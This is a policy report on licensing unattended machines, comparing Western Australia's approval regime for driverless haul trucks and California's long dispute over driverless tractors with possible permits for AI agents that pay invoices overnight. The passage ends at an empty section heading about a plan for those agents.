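# Licensing unattended AI agents: lessons from autonomous farm and mine machinery

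## The machines, the agents and the idea of a licence

Autonomous work machines are vehicles that do a job, such as hauling ore or tilling soil, without a driver. Mining companies have run driverless haul trucks commercially since 2008, and some farmers now use tractors and orchard sprayers with nobody aboard. Software agents, which are newer, are AI systems that carry out tasks unattended by taking actions in other computer systems, such as sending messages, editing files, buying goods and making payments. For both machines and agents, somebody has to decide beforehand what they may do alone, where they may do it, and who is responsible for any damage. Mine operators and their regulators have had well over a decade of practice at this, much more than companies that deploy agents.

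A machine or an agent works unattended when nobody is at the controls and nobody watches each action. Someone on call may still supervise it, and its work still has limits, which matter as much as the absence of a human. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015) uses "autonomous" to cover a machine that does its tasks "within a set of defined operations without human intervention or direct control".

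### How a driverless haul truck works

A haul truck carries rock from a shovel to a crusher or a waste dump and comes back empty, over the same few roads, day and night. According to Komatsu's *Autonomous haulage system*, the Japanese manufacturer's own account of its product, each truck carries a detailed map of the mine's haul roads, loading areas, dumps and refuelling bays. Precision GPS fixes the truck's position on the map. Radar and laser sensors detect other vehicles, and the truck slows or stops for them. A central controller assigns the truck's route over a wireless network, but nobody steers it remotely.

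A person usually still operates the shovel from its cab. As an empty truck approaches, the operator marks the loading spot on a touch screen, releases the truck into it, fills the truck, then releases it towards the dump.

Trucks avoid meeting head-on mostly because a central system keeps track of which truck may use each stretch of road. Hitachi, another truck maker, borrowed its method from the railways. Its system gives one truck permission to enter a stretch and keeps other trucks out until the first has cleared it. The company chose this method because following every truck's position in real time takes a great deal of data, and the capacity of the wireless link limits how many trucks a mine can run.

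Water carts, graders and pickups driven by people still use the same roads. Their drivers have a screen that shows where the driverless trucks are and the path each one is allowed to take, called its "permission line". If a crewed vehicle strays across that line, the truck brakes. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) emphasises the design of this screen, because a driver who misreads it can end up in front of a truck that cannot stop in time.

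So the machine is the trucks together with the maps, the radio network and the control room, which the industry calls an autonomous haulage system. *Mine Planning Adaptations for the Integration of Autonomous Haulage Systems* (2026), a review of the research, divides the system into sensing and positioning, communications, decision-making, and supervisory control. Much of this is outside the truck, so an inspector who approved only the vehicle would miss it.

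Driverless trucks appeal to mines partly because they need fewer workers. Komatsu estimates that one large truck running around the clock needs five drivers, allowing for shift changes and fly-in rosters, while a single controller per shift can supervise a whole driverless fleet. The review gives 4.5 people per crewed truck and fewer than 0.8 per driverless one. At 0.8 people per truck, a driverless fleet of 50 would still need 40 people, so Komatsu's figure of one controller per shift is fair for the control room but leaves out most of the workforce.

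### Tractors and orchard sprayers

A driverless tractor works in a much simpler setting. There is typically no dispatcher and no traffic to avoid, just one tractor in one field and a farmer with a phone. In AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025), a John Deere manager describes the routine. The farmer pulls into a field he has already mapped, sets how he wants the soil worked, adjusts the tool and leaves the tractor to till the field alone.

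Deere's tractor relies on cameras, where Komatsu's truck uses radar and laser. In its announcement, John Deere (2025) describes 16 cameras on the cab roof that give a view all the way round the tractor and the implement behind it. The company sells them in an upgrade kit for tractors farmers may already own, some from the 2020 model year, and either a dealer or the farmer can fit the cameras. A mining company has to plan roads, radio coverage and staffing around driverless trucks, which gives a regulator plenty of notice, whereas a farmer can convert an ordinary tractor in the yard.

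Quint Pottinger of Kentucky did something close to that. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) reports that three years of drought had left him with few other costs to cut, so he put a driverless retrofit kit on a smaller tractor with an eight-row planter. On planting days in the spring of 2026, he woke the tractor's computer by text message at about 5:30 in the morning, checked the cameras and started the tractor by six. It planted until around midnight. He sowed 2,000 acres this way, though the combine still had a driver at harvest.

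Orchard sprayers are a third design. GUSS, a Californian manufacturer that Deere bought in August 2025, builds machines that drive between rows of trees or vines using GPS and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. One person can supervise up to eight of them remotely. Announcing the purchase, John Deere (2025) reported more than 250 GUSS machines in service worldwide, with a total of 500,000 hours of driverless work, or roughly 2,000 hours each. The pesticide they spray is a danger as well as their wheels. According to John Deere (2024), the electric model automatically pauses spraying when people come close.

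These sprayers count as unattended even though a supervisor is on duty. Nobody looking after eight machines sees everything that each of them does.

### How many there are

Komatsu began a trial of driverless haul trucks at a copper mine in Chile in 2005. The mine's owner, the state company Codelco, started the first commercial fleet in January 2008, and Rio Tinto followed at an Australian iron ore mine late that year, according to *Komatsu celebrates decade of autonomous operation*. Growth was slow for a long time. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report 1,070 such trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, and cite a forecast of more than 1,800 by the end of 2025.

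The world passed that figure by mid-2024. The trade outlet Mining Technology published counts for July 2024 and July 2025 from the research firm GlobalData, and GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) gives the count for July 2026. The last column is the total minus China's count.

| | World | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
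| July 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

Nearly all the recent growth has been in China. Outside China, the fleet grew by about 6% in the latest year. In 2025, Mining Technology forecast a world total of close to 5,000 by the end of 2030, but that forecast was out of date about a year later.

GlobalData's 2026 total is a poor match for the 2022 figure because it includes trucks that are only "autonomous-ready", meaning that they could run without a driver but may not yet do so. Some of the Chinese rise may also come from better counting. David Kurtz, who heads mining research at GlobalData, spoke in Mining Technology of the number "identified" in China, so some trucks may have been at work before outside observers listed them. Still, these problems are very unlikely to account for the whole increase. Individual manufacturers' figures also suggest growth.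 Komatsu put its 1,000th driverless truck of the largest class into service in April 2026, at a gold mine in Nevada, according to *Komatsu becomes first OEM to commission 1,000 ultra-class autonomous haul trucks* (an OEM is an original equipment manufacturer).

The best-documented approach to regulating driverless mine trucks no longer governs most of them. Two of the four guidance documents that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite on driverless mining come from Australian state regulators, and none comes from China, where two-thirds of the trucks now are.

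Farms are well behind. No American farmer planted a whole crop without a driver until 2026. CropLife magazine and Purdue University surveyed 96 farm-supply dealers, most of them in the Midwest, for *Precision Ag's Changing Landscape* (2026). The dealers said that most acres in their areas are farmed with guidance, which helps steer a tractor that still has someone in the seat. They put adoption of newer technologies, including driverless grain carts, mostly below 10%.

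### Why mines moved first

Part of the gap is economic. Bulk mining runs continuously and on a huge scale, so a truck that never stops for a shift change quickly recovers the cost of its electronics. A planter takes longer because it works for only a few weeks in spring.

Control over the site explains more of what a regulator would care about. One company runs the mine, so it decides who enters, where the roads go and which vehicles use them, and it can train everyone on the site. The Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends controlled entry points, separate roads for light vehicles where possible, and awareness training for everyone, including people who never go near a truck. The mine can also keep drivers out until they have learned what a permission line is.

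A farmer doesn't have this kind of control over a field. Hired crews come and go, often working for a contractor. Neighbours cut across, and children live on the farm. None of them has had a safety briefing, and most fields have no gate to keep them out until they have. California still bars driverless tractors from fields where people work, and the openness of fields largely explains why anyone would want such a rule.

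### Software agents, and two hundred of them paying invoices

Current software agents are built around a language model. An agent receives a goal in words, picks a step and carries it out with a tool such as a browser, an email account or a payment system. It then picks the next step based on the result, and continues until it finishes the job or gives up. As of late 2026, agents write and test software, answer customers, search the web and make purchases, and companies leave them running for hours, sometimes in large teams. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent, and the deployer, often a different company, puts it to work.

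Suppose a company wants 200 software agents to pay its suppliers' invoices overnight. Each agent opens an invoice, compares it with the purchase order and delivery record, checks the supplier's bank details and instructs the bank to pay. Each agent makes one payment every two minutes, so together they make 100 a minute, or 48,000 in an eight-hour night. A manager is on call at home, but nobody looks at individual payments before the money leaves.

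An agent might make an ordinary mistake, such as paying the same invoice twice or sending money to an account number that a fraudster has slipped into a supplier's records. A person in the accounts department can make the same mistakes, but people work more slowly, and a colleague may well not make them. If all 200 agents run on the same model with the same instructions, a fault in one is quite likely a fault in the rest.

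Requiring a permit for an agent that pays bills can seem absurd when the sums are small. The agent cannot physically injure anyone, a mistaken payment is sometimes recoverable, and a company may gamble with its own money. The case for a permit is stronger when the loss falls on others, such as a small supplier who cannot make payroll because the money it was owed went to a thief.

The accounts office resembles both a mine and a field. The company controls its own payment system much as a mine controls its roads, so it can decide which accounts an agent may touch and how much it may spend. But anyone with an email address can send the office an invoice, just as strangers can walk into a field.

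### What a licence is

A licence is permission that a person or company must have before starting an activity, from a body that can refuse it or later take it away. Driving licences work like this, and the plan for driverless operation that a Western Australian mine must submit for approval works in roughly the same way. If the invoice company needed a licence, the 200 agents would stay switched off until somebody outside the company agreed to let them run.

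People often use the word "licence" for weaker arrangements, such as standards and codes of practice. A standard describes good design or good practice. Engineers can build to it and buyers can insist on it, but it does not by itself stop anyone who ignores it. Grain Producers Australia developed its *Code of Practice* (2021) with the machinery trade and with acknowledgement to Western Australia's mining code. It offers farmers guidance on driverless machines, but they do not need approval from the growers' body to use them. Such guidance can still have legal consequences. Under the mining code's own terms, a court may rely on that code when deciding what precautions were reasonably practicable.

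A liability rule determines who pays after harm has happened. If the agents send a supplier's money to a thief, the rule decides whether the loss stays with the supplier or moves to the deployer, the developer or the bank. The risk of having to pay may well make the deployer careful, but the rule does not require anyone to check the agents before their first night running unattended.

An insurance condition is a term in a private contract. An insurer might cover mistaken payments only if a person approves every transfer above a certain sum, and a company that ignored the condition could have its claim refused. That can feel much like a licence, particularly if customers or lenders refuse to deal with an uninsured firm. But where nobody insists on cover, the company can decline the policy and start the agents anyway.

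## Deciding what needs permission: California's driverless tractors

Anyone who wants to license unattended work must first decide which work needs a licence. Californians have been arguing about this for farm machinery since 2018. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, whose seven members the governor appoints, writes the state's workplace safety rules. The Division of Occupational Safety and Health (Cal/OSHA) inspects workplaces and enforces them.

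### A rule from the 1970s

Section 3441(b) of the state's workplace safety code requires all self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The operator can ride somewhere other than the normal seat if the controls for starting, stopping and changing speed are within easy reach. The operator can get off the machine only if a furrow in the soil guides it, and must then have a good view of its path and of any employees nearby, stay within 10 feet of the controls and keep the speed to two miles an hour or less.

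Kernazitskas (2022), in *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation*, dates the rule to the mid to late 1970s and thinks its drafters probably did not foresee driverless smart tractors, though they may have known about cruder driverless machines. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA official defends driverless tractor ban before stepping down* traces the rule to tomato harvesters that followed furrows with nobody driving, which fits the rule's furrow exception. A later Agri-Pulse report instead describes the rule's purpose as preventing rollovers and stopping drivers from jumping off moving machines.

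Either way, the rule covers a machine because it is self-propelled and works on a farm, whatever its weight and, on a plain reading, whether or not anyone else is in the field.

The wording also fits some newer machines poorly. Staff of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board gave the example of the GUSS orchard sprayer, which has no normal driving position and no onboard controls for an operator to stand at.

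### Two petitions

Anyone may petition the board to change a rule, and the board must answer within six months. In November 2018 the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM), a trade group, asked the board to add a sentence letting an operator run an autonomous machine from elsewhere, provided the farm used it "in accordance with manufacturers' instructions and guidance". This would in effect have let manufacturers set the safety conditions for their own products.

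In May 2019 the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board (2019) denied Petition 571. Cal/OSHA had visited two sites and recommended denial because there was very little data on the equipment's safety. The board's staff were struck by how varied the machines were, from a robotic milker that cows walk up to when they like to a cart that collects grain from a moving combine. The staff listed eight subjects for an advisory committee to discuss, including hacking and whether safety features would work in real conditions, but the board did not order a committee.

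Monarch Tractor, a Californian company whose electric tractor can run with or without a driver, tried again in December 2021 with Petition 596, which had far more detailed conditions. The technology would first have to work for 500 hours or a year with an operator aboard, then for another 500 hours across all four seasons with a remote operator on site. A single close call would keep it from moving to the next stage. Farms would post warning signs visible from 50 feet, and the tractor would have to stop before anyone came within seven feet of it. The manufacturer would still certify its own compliance. Monarch based these conditions on an experimental variance that Cal/OSHA had already granted for two farms, which temporarily allowed them to depart from the rule.

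Cal/OSHA opposed this petition too. According to the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, the agency thought the data were not enough to show that an autonomous tractor was as safe as one with a human operator, and wanted results from the two farms first. It also rejected Monarch's claim that the rule was ambiguous.

The board's staff disagreed. Kernazitskas, a senior safety engineer, pointed out that the rule does not make clear whether someone watching a tractor on a phone is "at the vehicular controls". He recommended an advisory committee and suggested that a new rule could treat a tractor differently depending on whether employees were absent, nearby or right beside it. Cal/OSHA took a similar position two years later.

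### The 4–3 vote

At the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's hearing on June 16, 2022, both sides argued that they were protecting farmworkers, according to the transcript, *Public Meeting and Business Meeting* (2022).

Anne Katten, a farmworker advocate at the California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation, feared that a sensor would fail when somebody had fallen in the tractor's path. She said that using a large driverless tractor alone in a wheat field was very different from using one among people harvesting grapes. Mitch Steiger of the California Labor Federation wanted both the sensors and a person on the machine, so that each could compensate for the other's failures.

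Growers answered that the driver is in danger too. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau argued that taking the driver off the tractor eliminates that danger. Monarch's petition had attributed about a third of farm deaths to tractor accidents. Taking the driver off the tractor also keeps them from breathing in pesticide while driving.

Steiger's argument is strong when a crew is working around the tractor but weak in an empty field, where the driver is the only person the tractor could hurt. Steven Fennimore, who studies weed control at the University of California, told the board that in 2019 he had watched an autonomous weeding machine work in a 20-acre field that was empty except for its attendant, who was running behind it to obey the rule.

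Stavros Vougloukas, who researches farm robots at the University of California, Davis, criticized both the regulator and the petitioner. He thought a trial on two farms was too small and the petition's conditions were too vague to guarantee a minimum level of safety. He said unforeseen failures would appear only after enough machines had worked for a long time in many kinds of field.

Board members disagreed about how to interpret the trial so far. Monarch had reported no accidents. Dave Harrison, a labour representative, put little weight on this because both farms were family-owned and non-union, and the industry's largely immigrant workers were unlikely to report a hazard. Chris Laszcz-Davis, a management representative, objected to waiting for the trial to finish before convening a committee. In her experience, the people affected by a project helped decide what data to collect.

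The board denied the petition by four votes to three, with members disagreeing mostly about timing. The minority wanted to start work on a new rule, while most of the majority wanted better data first, preferably from farms with unionised workers. Over the next two years, the board also turned down requests for an advisory committee.

### The exposure test

Cal/OSHA changed course in a memo dated August 30, 2024. It dropped its opposition to changing the rule. It also explained that it could not enforce the existing rule where no employee could reach the machine's "zone of danger". A grower can apply this test in four steps:

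1. Ask whether the field is a place of employment. Cal/OSHA has authority only over workplaces, and Rice Farming, a trade magazine, reported that a field with no employees present does not count as one.
2. Work out where the machine could hurt someone. This is the zone of danger, and for a sprayer it would sensibly include the area that the chemicals can reach.
3. Ask whether any employee could get into that zone while the machine is working. A crew due back after lunch matters even if the field is empty now.
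4. If no employee could, run the machine with nobody aboard. If one could, section 3441(b) applies in full and the machine needs an operator at the controls.

The GUSS sprayers show why the third step concerns the zone and not the whole farm. Their supervisor is an employee at work, but sits with a laptop in a pickup at the side of the field, well away from the spray.

Years before the memo, ISHN's *Equipment makers want Cal/OSHA to change ag equipment regulation* reported the agency's view that the rule applied only when workers were in the field with the machine. Haynes Boone, a law firm, described the same advice and warned that farms would have to judge for themselves whether workers would be in the zone of danger. A farm that judged wrongly could face a citation. The presence of an attendant in Fennimore's story suggests that informal advice had not reassured everyone, so putting it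 in a memo was an improvement.

The text of the rule has not changed, so growers still have only the agency's account of what it can enforce. The Mendocino Voice (2026) described six vineyard robots near Hopland that work at night, using ultraviolet light to kill mildew. The county's agricultural commissioner thought their use fit the empty-field reading, but Cal/OSHA had not confirmed this.

The test also covers only employees, so Cal/OSHA can treat a field as empty while a neighbour or child is walking through it.

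Cal/OSHA also proposed that a new rule might start with machines that weigh under 500 pounds, have less than 20 horsepower, and move at under two miles an hour. The reasoning is sound, though incomplete. The vineyard robots weigh about 900 pounds each, roughly a tenth as much as a tractor with a spray rig. A 9,000-pound tractor and rig moving at eight miles an hour has nearly 300 times the kinetic energy of a 500-pound robot moving at two, so a person in the robot's way is much less likely to be seriously hurt if its sensors fail.

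But few useful machines would qualify. The vineyard robots are already too heavy, and the speed limit is the same as the one for the furrow-guided machines of the 1970s. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* objected that commercial models travel at 8 to 12 miles an hour, and that farms in other states were already using equipment far beyond the proposed limits.

### Four options and no decision

In November 2024 the board finally ordered its staff to convene an advisory committee and plan how to collect data. The committee had 26 members from labour, manufacturing, farming, universities and state agencies, according to Agri-Pulse's *California weighs benefit of standards proxy data in autonomous agriculture*. It met three times in 2025, and one meeting included a field demonstration in Salinas.

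The committee found almost no data on injuries from autonomous tractors, in California or abroad. Accident reports generally don't distinguish autonomous tractors from ordinary ones. Staff then gave the board four options, which Agri-Pulse described. The last column below shows what would make a machine subject to each option.

| Option | What it would mean | What would trigger it |
|---|---|---|
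| 1 | Only light, low-powered, slow machines could run driverless in fields with people | The machine's size, power and speed |
| 2 | Testing would need a safety driver or an observer nearby | Being at the testing stage |
| 3 | Cal/OSHA would approve equipment before commercial use, and companies would promptly report accidents and near misses | Being self-propelled and autonomous |
| 4 | No new rule, though companies could still apply for variances | Section 3441(b), as the 2024 memo limits it |

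Cal-OSHA Reporter's *California’s Ag Workforce of the Future* presented the third option as the staff's recommendation, for farm operations where workers are present.

Manufacturers and growers disliked all three active options. Little doubted that an agency with a long regulatory backlog could approve machines without serious delay. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers expected hundreds of applications from dozens of companies whose systems change every few years. He proposed an interim period in which machines could run while the state gathered its own data. Connie Bowen, an investor in farm technology, said that start-ups raising money every 18 months would fail if a permit took a year or more. AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025) estimated that a staged process modelled on California's rules for self-driving cars could take close to a decade. AEM has an obvious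 interest in a quick answer, but the worry about capacity is reasonable, because an approval system that nobody can staff would in effect ban the machines.

Labour representatives wanted better information first, and Rob Carrion of the Operating Engineers union argued that records of incidents and near misses would lead to better decisions. John Shutske, an agricultural safety researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and other safety specialists suggested combining design standards, geofences, notices to workers, recorders that log near misses, and a final performance review for tractor models meant to work near people.

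Miiller told The Mendocino Voice that unions wanted data from Californian farms, "and that data cannot be collected under existing law". This slightly overstates the restriction, because an experimental variance allows a trial and the 2024 memo lets machines build up hours in empty fields. But those hours provide little evidence of how a tractor behaves when a picker steps out from behind a vine, which is what the unions most want to know.

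The board received the options in November 2025. According to AEM, it declined to vote on the committee's recommendation and told the committee to find something faster and better suited to farming. Agri-Pulse reported that the chair, Joe Alioto, called the document purely informational and said no decision would come soon. The Mendocino Voice checked every board agenda from January to August 2026 and found no item on autonomous equipment.

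The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* then announced an online stakeholder meeting for December 1, 2026. The notice calls it the "1st Meeting", although the earlier committee had met three times, and lists the sections of the code to be revised as "TBD". Neither the board nor the farm press appears to have reported an outcome by December 5. The meeting could not have changed the rule, because an advisory meeting only discusses revisions and the board has to adopt them. Section 3441(b) remains unchanged eight years after the first petition.

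### The same machines elsewhere

Federal workplace rules have no equivalent requirement, as Cal/OSHA noted when it evaluated the first petition. In what it called a quick review, Haynes Boone found no similar limit in any other state's programme. One manufacturer said in Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation* that it operates freely in every other state.

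Katten responded to this kind of comparison by saying that Californian farming needs many more workers than Midwestern farming does. That is a fair response for Iowa, but less so for Arizona. Fennimore told the board that the Yuma Valley in winter has the same crops as Salinas and is just as full of workers, yet Arizona does not regulate the machines. The lack of regulation doesn't show that the machines are safe there, however. If accident reports do not record whether a tractor had a driver, a serious problem could be missing from a state's statistics.

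Little complained that California's ban applies only to agriculture, while similar equipment already runs without a rider in the state's parks and on its roadsides and sports fields. A driverless machine may therefore cross a college playing field, but a similar one needs an operator in a vineyard where people are working, even though students have had no more training than pickers in keeping clear of it.

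Whatever justified the distinction in the 1970s, it now doesn't match how dangerous a machine is or how many people are near it. The exposure test only partly corrects this. It exempts farm machines when no workers are around but adds no protection for people on the playing field.

### What an agent is, or whom it can reach

A regulator of software agents would face the same choice. It could require permission based on an agent's characteristics, as Cal/OSHA's starting class does with weight, power and speed, or based on whom the agent's actions can harm.

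The first approach is easier to check. A regulator might require permission for every agent built on a model above some level of ability, or for every agent that acts without approval at each step. But an agent that summarises invoices for a manager can later be given access to the bank and pay them. The model is the same, and the danger comes from the new access.

Size limits also work less well for software. A light, slow robot can do only limited damage to the person it hits, but a limit on each software agent or payment does not limit the total loss. Suppose a regulator exempted any agent that could pay no more than $100 at a time. The company's 200 agents make 48,000 payments in a night, so together they could still send $4.8 million to the wrong places.

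So reach is the better trigger. But on a literal reading of the first step in California's test, the company using the invoice agents would need no permission, because no employee is near the danger. The accounts office is empty at night and the manager on call is at home. Cal/OSHA counts only employees because its legal authority is limited to them. A licence for software would have to count anyone the agents could seriously harm, including suppliers and other outsiders.

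With that change, the rest of the test works quite well. The zone of danger is every account the agents can pay and every record they can alter. Suppliers who are waiting to be paid are in it from the start. If the company tries the agents out on copies of old invoices, with no connection to the bank, nobody is in the zone, and the company doesn't need permission until the agents can move real money.

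The company might have the agents prepare payments overnight for a person to release in the morning. That protects suppliers, and makes the case comparable to a driverless tractor in an empty field, only if the person really checks the payments. At ten seconds each, 48,000 payments would take about 133 hours to review. If a clerk approves the whole batch with one click, the agents' mistakes reach suppliers just as before.

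### Where the test breaks down

The exposure test depends on danger having a location. A farmer can look over a field, keep the crew out and put up a sign, and people nearby can usually see a tractor coming. A supplier 1,000 miles away can't see that an agent is about to send its payment to a thief, so it can't avoid the loss. It may learn that an agent handled the payment only when it asks why the money never arrived.

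The supplier agreed only to sell goods and be paid for them, so it hasn't accepted the risk either. A contract could help by telling suppliers that agents will handle their payments and offering them an alternative, although a small supplier can rarely dispute a large customer's terms. Some of the people affected will have no contract. If a fraudster opens the receiving account in a stranger's name, the stranger may have to explain to a bank or the police why a company they have never heard of paid them.

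The boundary is also harder to find for an AI agent, because one that can send email can reach anyone with an address, while a tractor can hurt only people it can physically reach. A company that lists only its approved suppliers may therefore leave out many of the people its agents could affect.

But a test based on reach alone would cover too many agents, because nearly every useful agent affects somebody outside the company, even one that only arranges meetings. A tractor can kill anyone in its way, so the regulator only needs to ask whether someone could be there. For software, the regulator also has to ask how large the loss could be and whether the victim could recover it. Otherwise it would face many times Miiller's hundreds of applications, mostly for agents whose worst mistakes would be minor, such as booking the wrong room.

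The threshold should apply to everything a deployer's agents can do together before a person is likely to notice and stop them. For the invoice company, that could be a whole night's payments. The sum that should require a licence is a matter of judgement, and the tractor dispute doesn't provide a figure to use.

An exemption also leaves the regulator knowing less about which machines are in use. In Mendocino County, the agricultural commissioner's office does not register, inspect or list driverless farm machines, and the commissioner could identify only one deployment with confidence. AI agents are harder to notice than a robot in a vineyard, which a passer-by can see. If deployers decide privately that their agents cannot affect anyone the rules are meant to protect, a regulator may not discover that they were wrong until someone reports a loss.

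## Approving a site and its operator: Western Australia's mines

California has spent eight years deciding whether a driverless tractor may work near people. Western Australia let mining companies run driverless trucks near people, but each company first had to explain how it would do so safely at its own mine. The state approved the company and its plan, of which the truck was only one part.

### The 2015 code

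The Department of Mines and Petroleum published guidance for the plan in its 2015 code of practice. Engineering News' *WA introduces world's first code of practice for autonomous mining* reported that the code took 18 months to develop, so work had probably begun before a driverless truck and a water cart collided at the state's Jimblebar mine in 2014. Mining companies, equipment makers and the department wrote the code together, and the mines minister approved it.

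In the code, "must" marks what legislation already requires, and "should" marks a recommendation. A mine that follows the code will usually satisfy the law, but it may use another method that is at least as safe. An inspector can cite the code, including its recommendations, when ordering a mine to fix something or stop work.

The overall standard is that a driverless operation should be at least as safe as a crewed one, even if the trucks lose their radio link. The code sets no speed limit and no minimum distance from people. Australia's Mining Monthly's *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* reports that Peter O'Loughlin, a senior mines inspector who helped bring in the state's approach, defended this flexibility at a mining conference, arguing that it lets the technology keep developing. But it leaves the mine to work out what is safe enough, and the inspector has to know enough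 to challenge the mine's judgment. California's rule that a tractor must have someone at the controls is much cruder, but anybody can see whether it is being followed.

The code sets out an order in which mines should consider precautions. A mine should first consider whether it can avoid the danger altogether, for example by stopping the trucks in bad weather. It should then try to separate people from trucks, perhaps by giving a maintenance crew another way in. After that, it can restrict certain functions to authorised staff, and change a truck's route or slow it down so that a collision would do less harm. Backup measures, such as systems that shut down safely when a part fails, limit the damage if these precautions don't work. Procedures and protective clothing rank lower because they do less to remove the danger.

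### Builders and operators

The code divides responsibility between system builders, who design, supply and install the trucks and their software, and system operators, who run them. The builder should take part in the first risk assessment of the site, give the operator evidence of testing, and explain which risks remain with all the safety features in place. The operator should decide whether the site is suitable, write the working procedures, train everyone and deal with the regulator. It should also check any radios and servers it supplies, because the builder's safety features may depend on them.

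This arrangement makes sense because neither side knows enough alone. The manufacturer knows how quickly a loaded truck can stop, while the mine operator knows which roads turn to mud after rain. The two may agree to divide the jobs differently, and a mining company that builds its own system takes on both roles.

The code doesn't apply to remote operations centres, although a mine's plan must describe its central control room. This is an awkward gap because much of the system is outside the truck. Rio Tinto, for example, monitors drills at several mines from consoles in Perth.

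### What the regulator approved

Under the law in force in 2015, a mine had to submit a project management plan. The one for driverless equipment had nine parts. They covered:

- the make-up of the system and its known limitations
- the areas where driverless trucks would run, and how crewed vehicles would mix with them
- what would happen when equipment or communications failed
- testing, maintenance, training and the gradual build-up of the fleet
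- how the mine would investigate failures.

The mine attached site plans, a detailed risk assessment and an emergency response plan. A mine that already had an approved plan and wanted to add driverless trucks submitted an addendum, because the department considered automation a substantial change to how the mine worked.

The State Mining Engineer, a government official, had to approve the plan before work started. According to DEMIRS, the department that later held this role, the target for assessing a plan was 30 working days, and inspectors would suspend a mine that operated without a plan.

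A company that bought identical trucks for a second mine needed a separate plan for that mine because its roads, radio coverage and workforce would be different. A truck that is safe on wide, separate roads, for example, may not be safe on a narrow one that it shares with pickups. A manufacturer therefore could not get a truck model approved once for every mine.

After approval, the code recommends commissioning the system in a separate area before the whole fleet starts work. Competent people should run written tests of the safety features, the trucks' performance and how the parts work together. Each result should identify the system version tested, so that nobody relies on a test of old software. The operator accepts the system only after formally dealing with any remaining defects. The code also suggests starting with a small, simple operation, then building up.

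By 2022, about two-thirds of the driverless haul trucks that researchers had counted worldwide were in Australia, so requiring approval site by site did not stop the industry from growing. It is harder to tell whether the requirement made the trucks safer, because every mine in the state needed a plan, which leaves no obvious group of similar mines for comparison.

### From approval to notice

That system ended on March 31, 2022, when new work health and safety laws took effect. Regulations under Western Australia's *Work Health and Safety Act 2020* require a mine to give the regulator 45 days' notice before introducing or substantially changing "externally-controlled" mobile equipment, which almost certainly includes driverless trucks. Under the changeover rules in the Department of Energy, Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Work Health and Safety (Mines) Regulations 2022*, an earlier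 approval of such equipment counts as that notice.

The notice contains much of what the old plan did, including the location, the equipment's safety features and limitations, and the risk assessment. The mine must also give a copy to any health and safety representative its workers have, and then run the equipment as the notice describes.

Mines now give the regulator advance warning, where they once needed something close to a licence. The regulator must acknowledge the notice unless it is incomplete, and if the regulator doesn't respond within 45 days, the law treats the notice as acknowledged. WorkSafe WA, the state's workplace safety regulator, explains the process to mines in the same way. An inspector alarmed by a complete notice would have to use other powers, such as an order prohibiting the work.

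The newer law is stricter about the company itself. Every mine must have a safety management system. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *New Western Australia work health and safety (WHS) laws commence*, described this system as "only vaguely comparable" to the old plan because its required contents are much more detailed. The mine must also appoint particular people to key safety posts. Its site senior executive must pass an exam on the legislation and have worked at a mine for at least two years. If a key post is vacant for seven days, mining must stop until the company fills it.

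The code predates the new law. Martin Ralph, WorkSafe's chief inspector of mines, told Australia's Mining Monthly that his agency was reviewing it to fit that law and newer technology, but no revised edition appears to have come out. The official page for the Department of Mines and Petroleum's code, last updated in February 2025, still offers the 2015 text. The code's safety advice is still useful, but its instructions on paperwork are for an approval that no longer exists.

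### New South Wales and the United States

New South Wales addressed driverless mining equipment later than Western Australia and had fewer driverless trucks. MINE Magazine's *Autonomous mining* dates the state's guideline on such equipment to September 2020. Burns (2022), in *Regulatory considerations for automation*, counted only one open-cut mine in the state with driverless haul trucks and said the regulator can prohibit equipment that may expose workers to serious risk. Under a broader scheme for hazardous mining work, described in the NSW Resources Regulator's *High risk activities notification*, a mine notifies the regulator of a listed activity, and the regulator can review the planning and safety measures.

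In the US, a rule adopted by the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration in December 2023 requires mines to have a written safety programme for the vehicles and mobile machinery they use on the surface. Mines do not need the agency's approval for the programme, and driverless trucks do not appear to need separate federal permission.

### The farm version

Grain Producers Australia modelled its *Agricultural Mobile Field Machinery with Autonomous Functions in Australia* (2021) on the mining code. Long passages are nearly identical, with "farm" in place of "mine". The farm code keeps the order of precautions, most of the project management plan's headings and the aim of being at least as safe as crewed work.

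The farm code's biggest change is to the plan, which mines submit to regulators as an application. A farm keeps the resulting documents on the farm, and the commissioning chapter leaves out the mining code's step for approval by regulators. One sentence copied from the mining code still describes submitting the plan as "a legislative requirement", but the farm code doesn't say who should receive it. The plan might therefore go unread until something goes wrong.

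The farm code also divides responsibility among manufacturers, importers, distributors, and machine owners and operators. This reflects how farmers buy machinery. A truck maker can send engineers to a mine that is ordering dozens of trucks, but a tractor maker on another continent will never see most of its customers' fields. Under the farm code, the distributor joins the risk assessment on the farm, which is sensible if the local dealer understands the software as well as the tractor.

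The farm code does slightly less for workers than the mining code, which requires the operator to consult workers about automation and its hazards. The matching item in the farm code covers consulting other owners and operators, although an appendix advises farms to involve their staff in safety.

The farm code had to address problems that the mining code didn't. A sprayer has to comply with pesticide law and keep chemicals out of waterways, including those that drain to the Great Barrier Reef. The farm code therefore adds buffer zones and makes the person who mixes the chemicals and starts the machine legally responsible for the spraying. Animals as well as people may wander into a field. Farmers also often need to drive machinery between fields on public roads, which they can't close or redesign. The farm code stops at the farm's edge and requires a human operator to have the machine in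 full view and under control on any public road.

### A plan for the invoice agents

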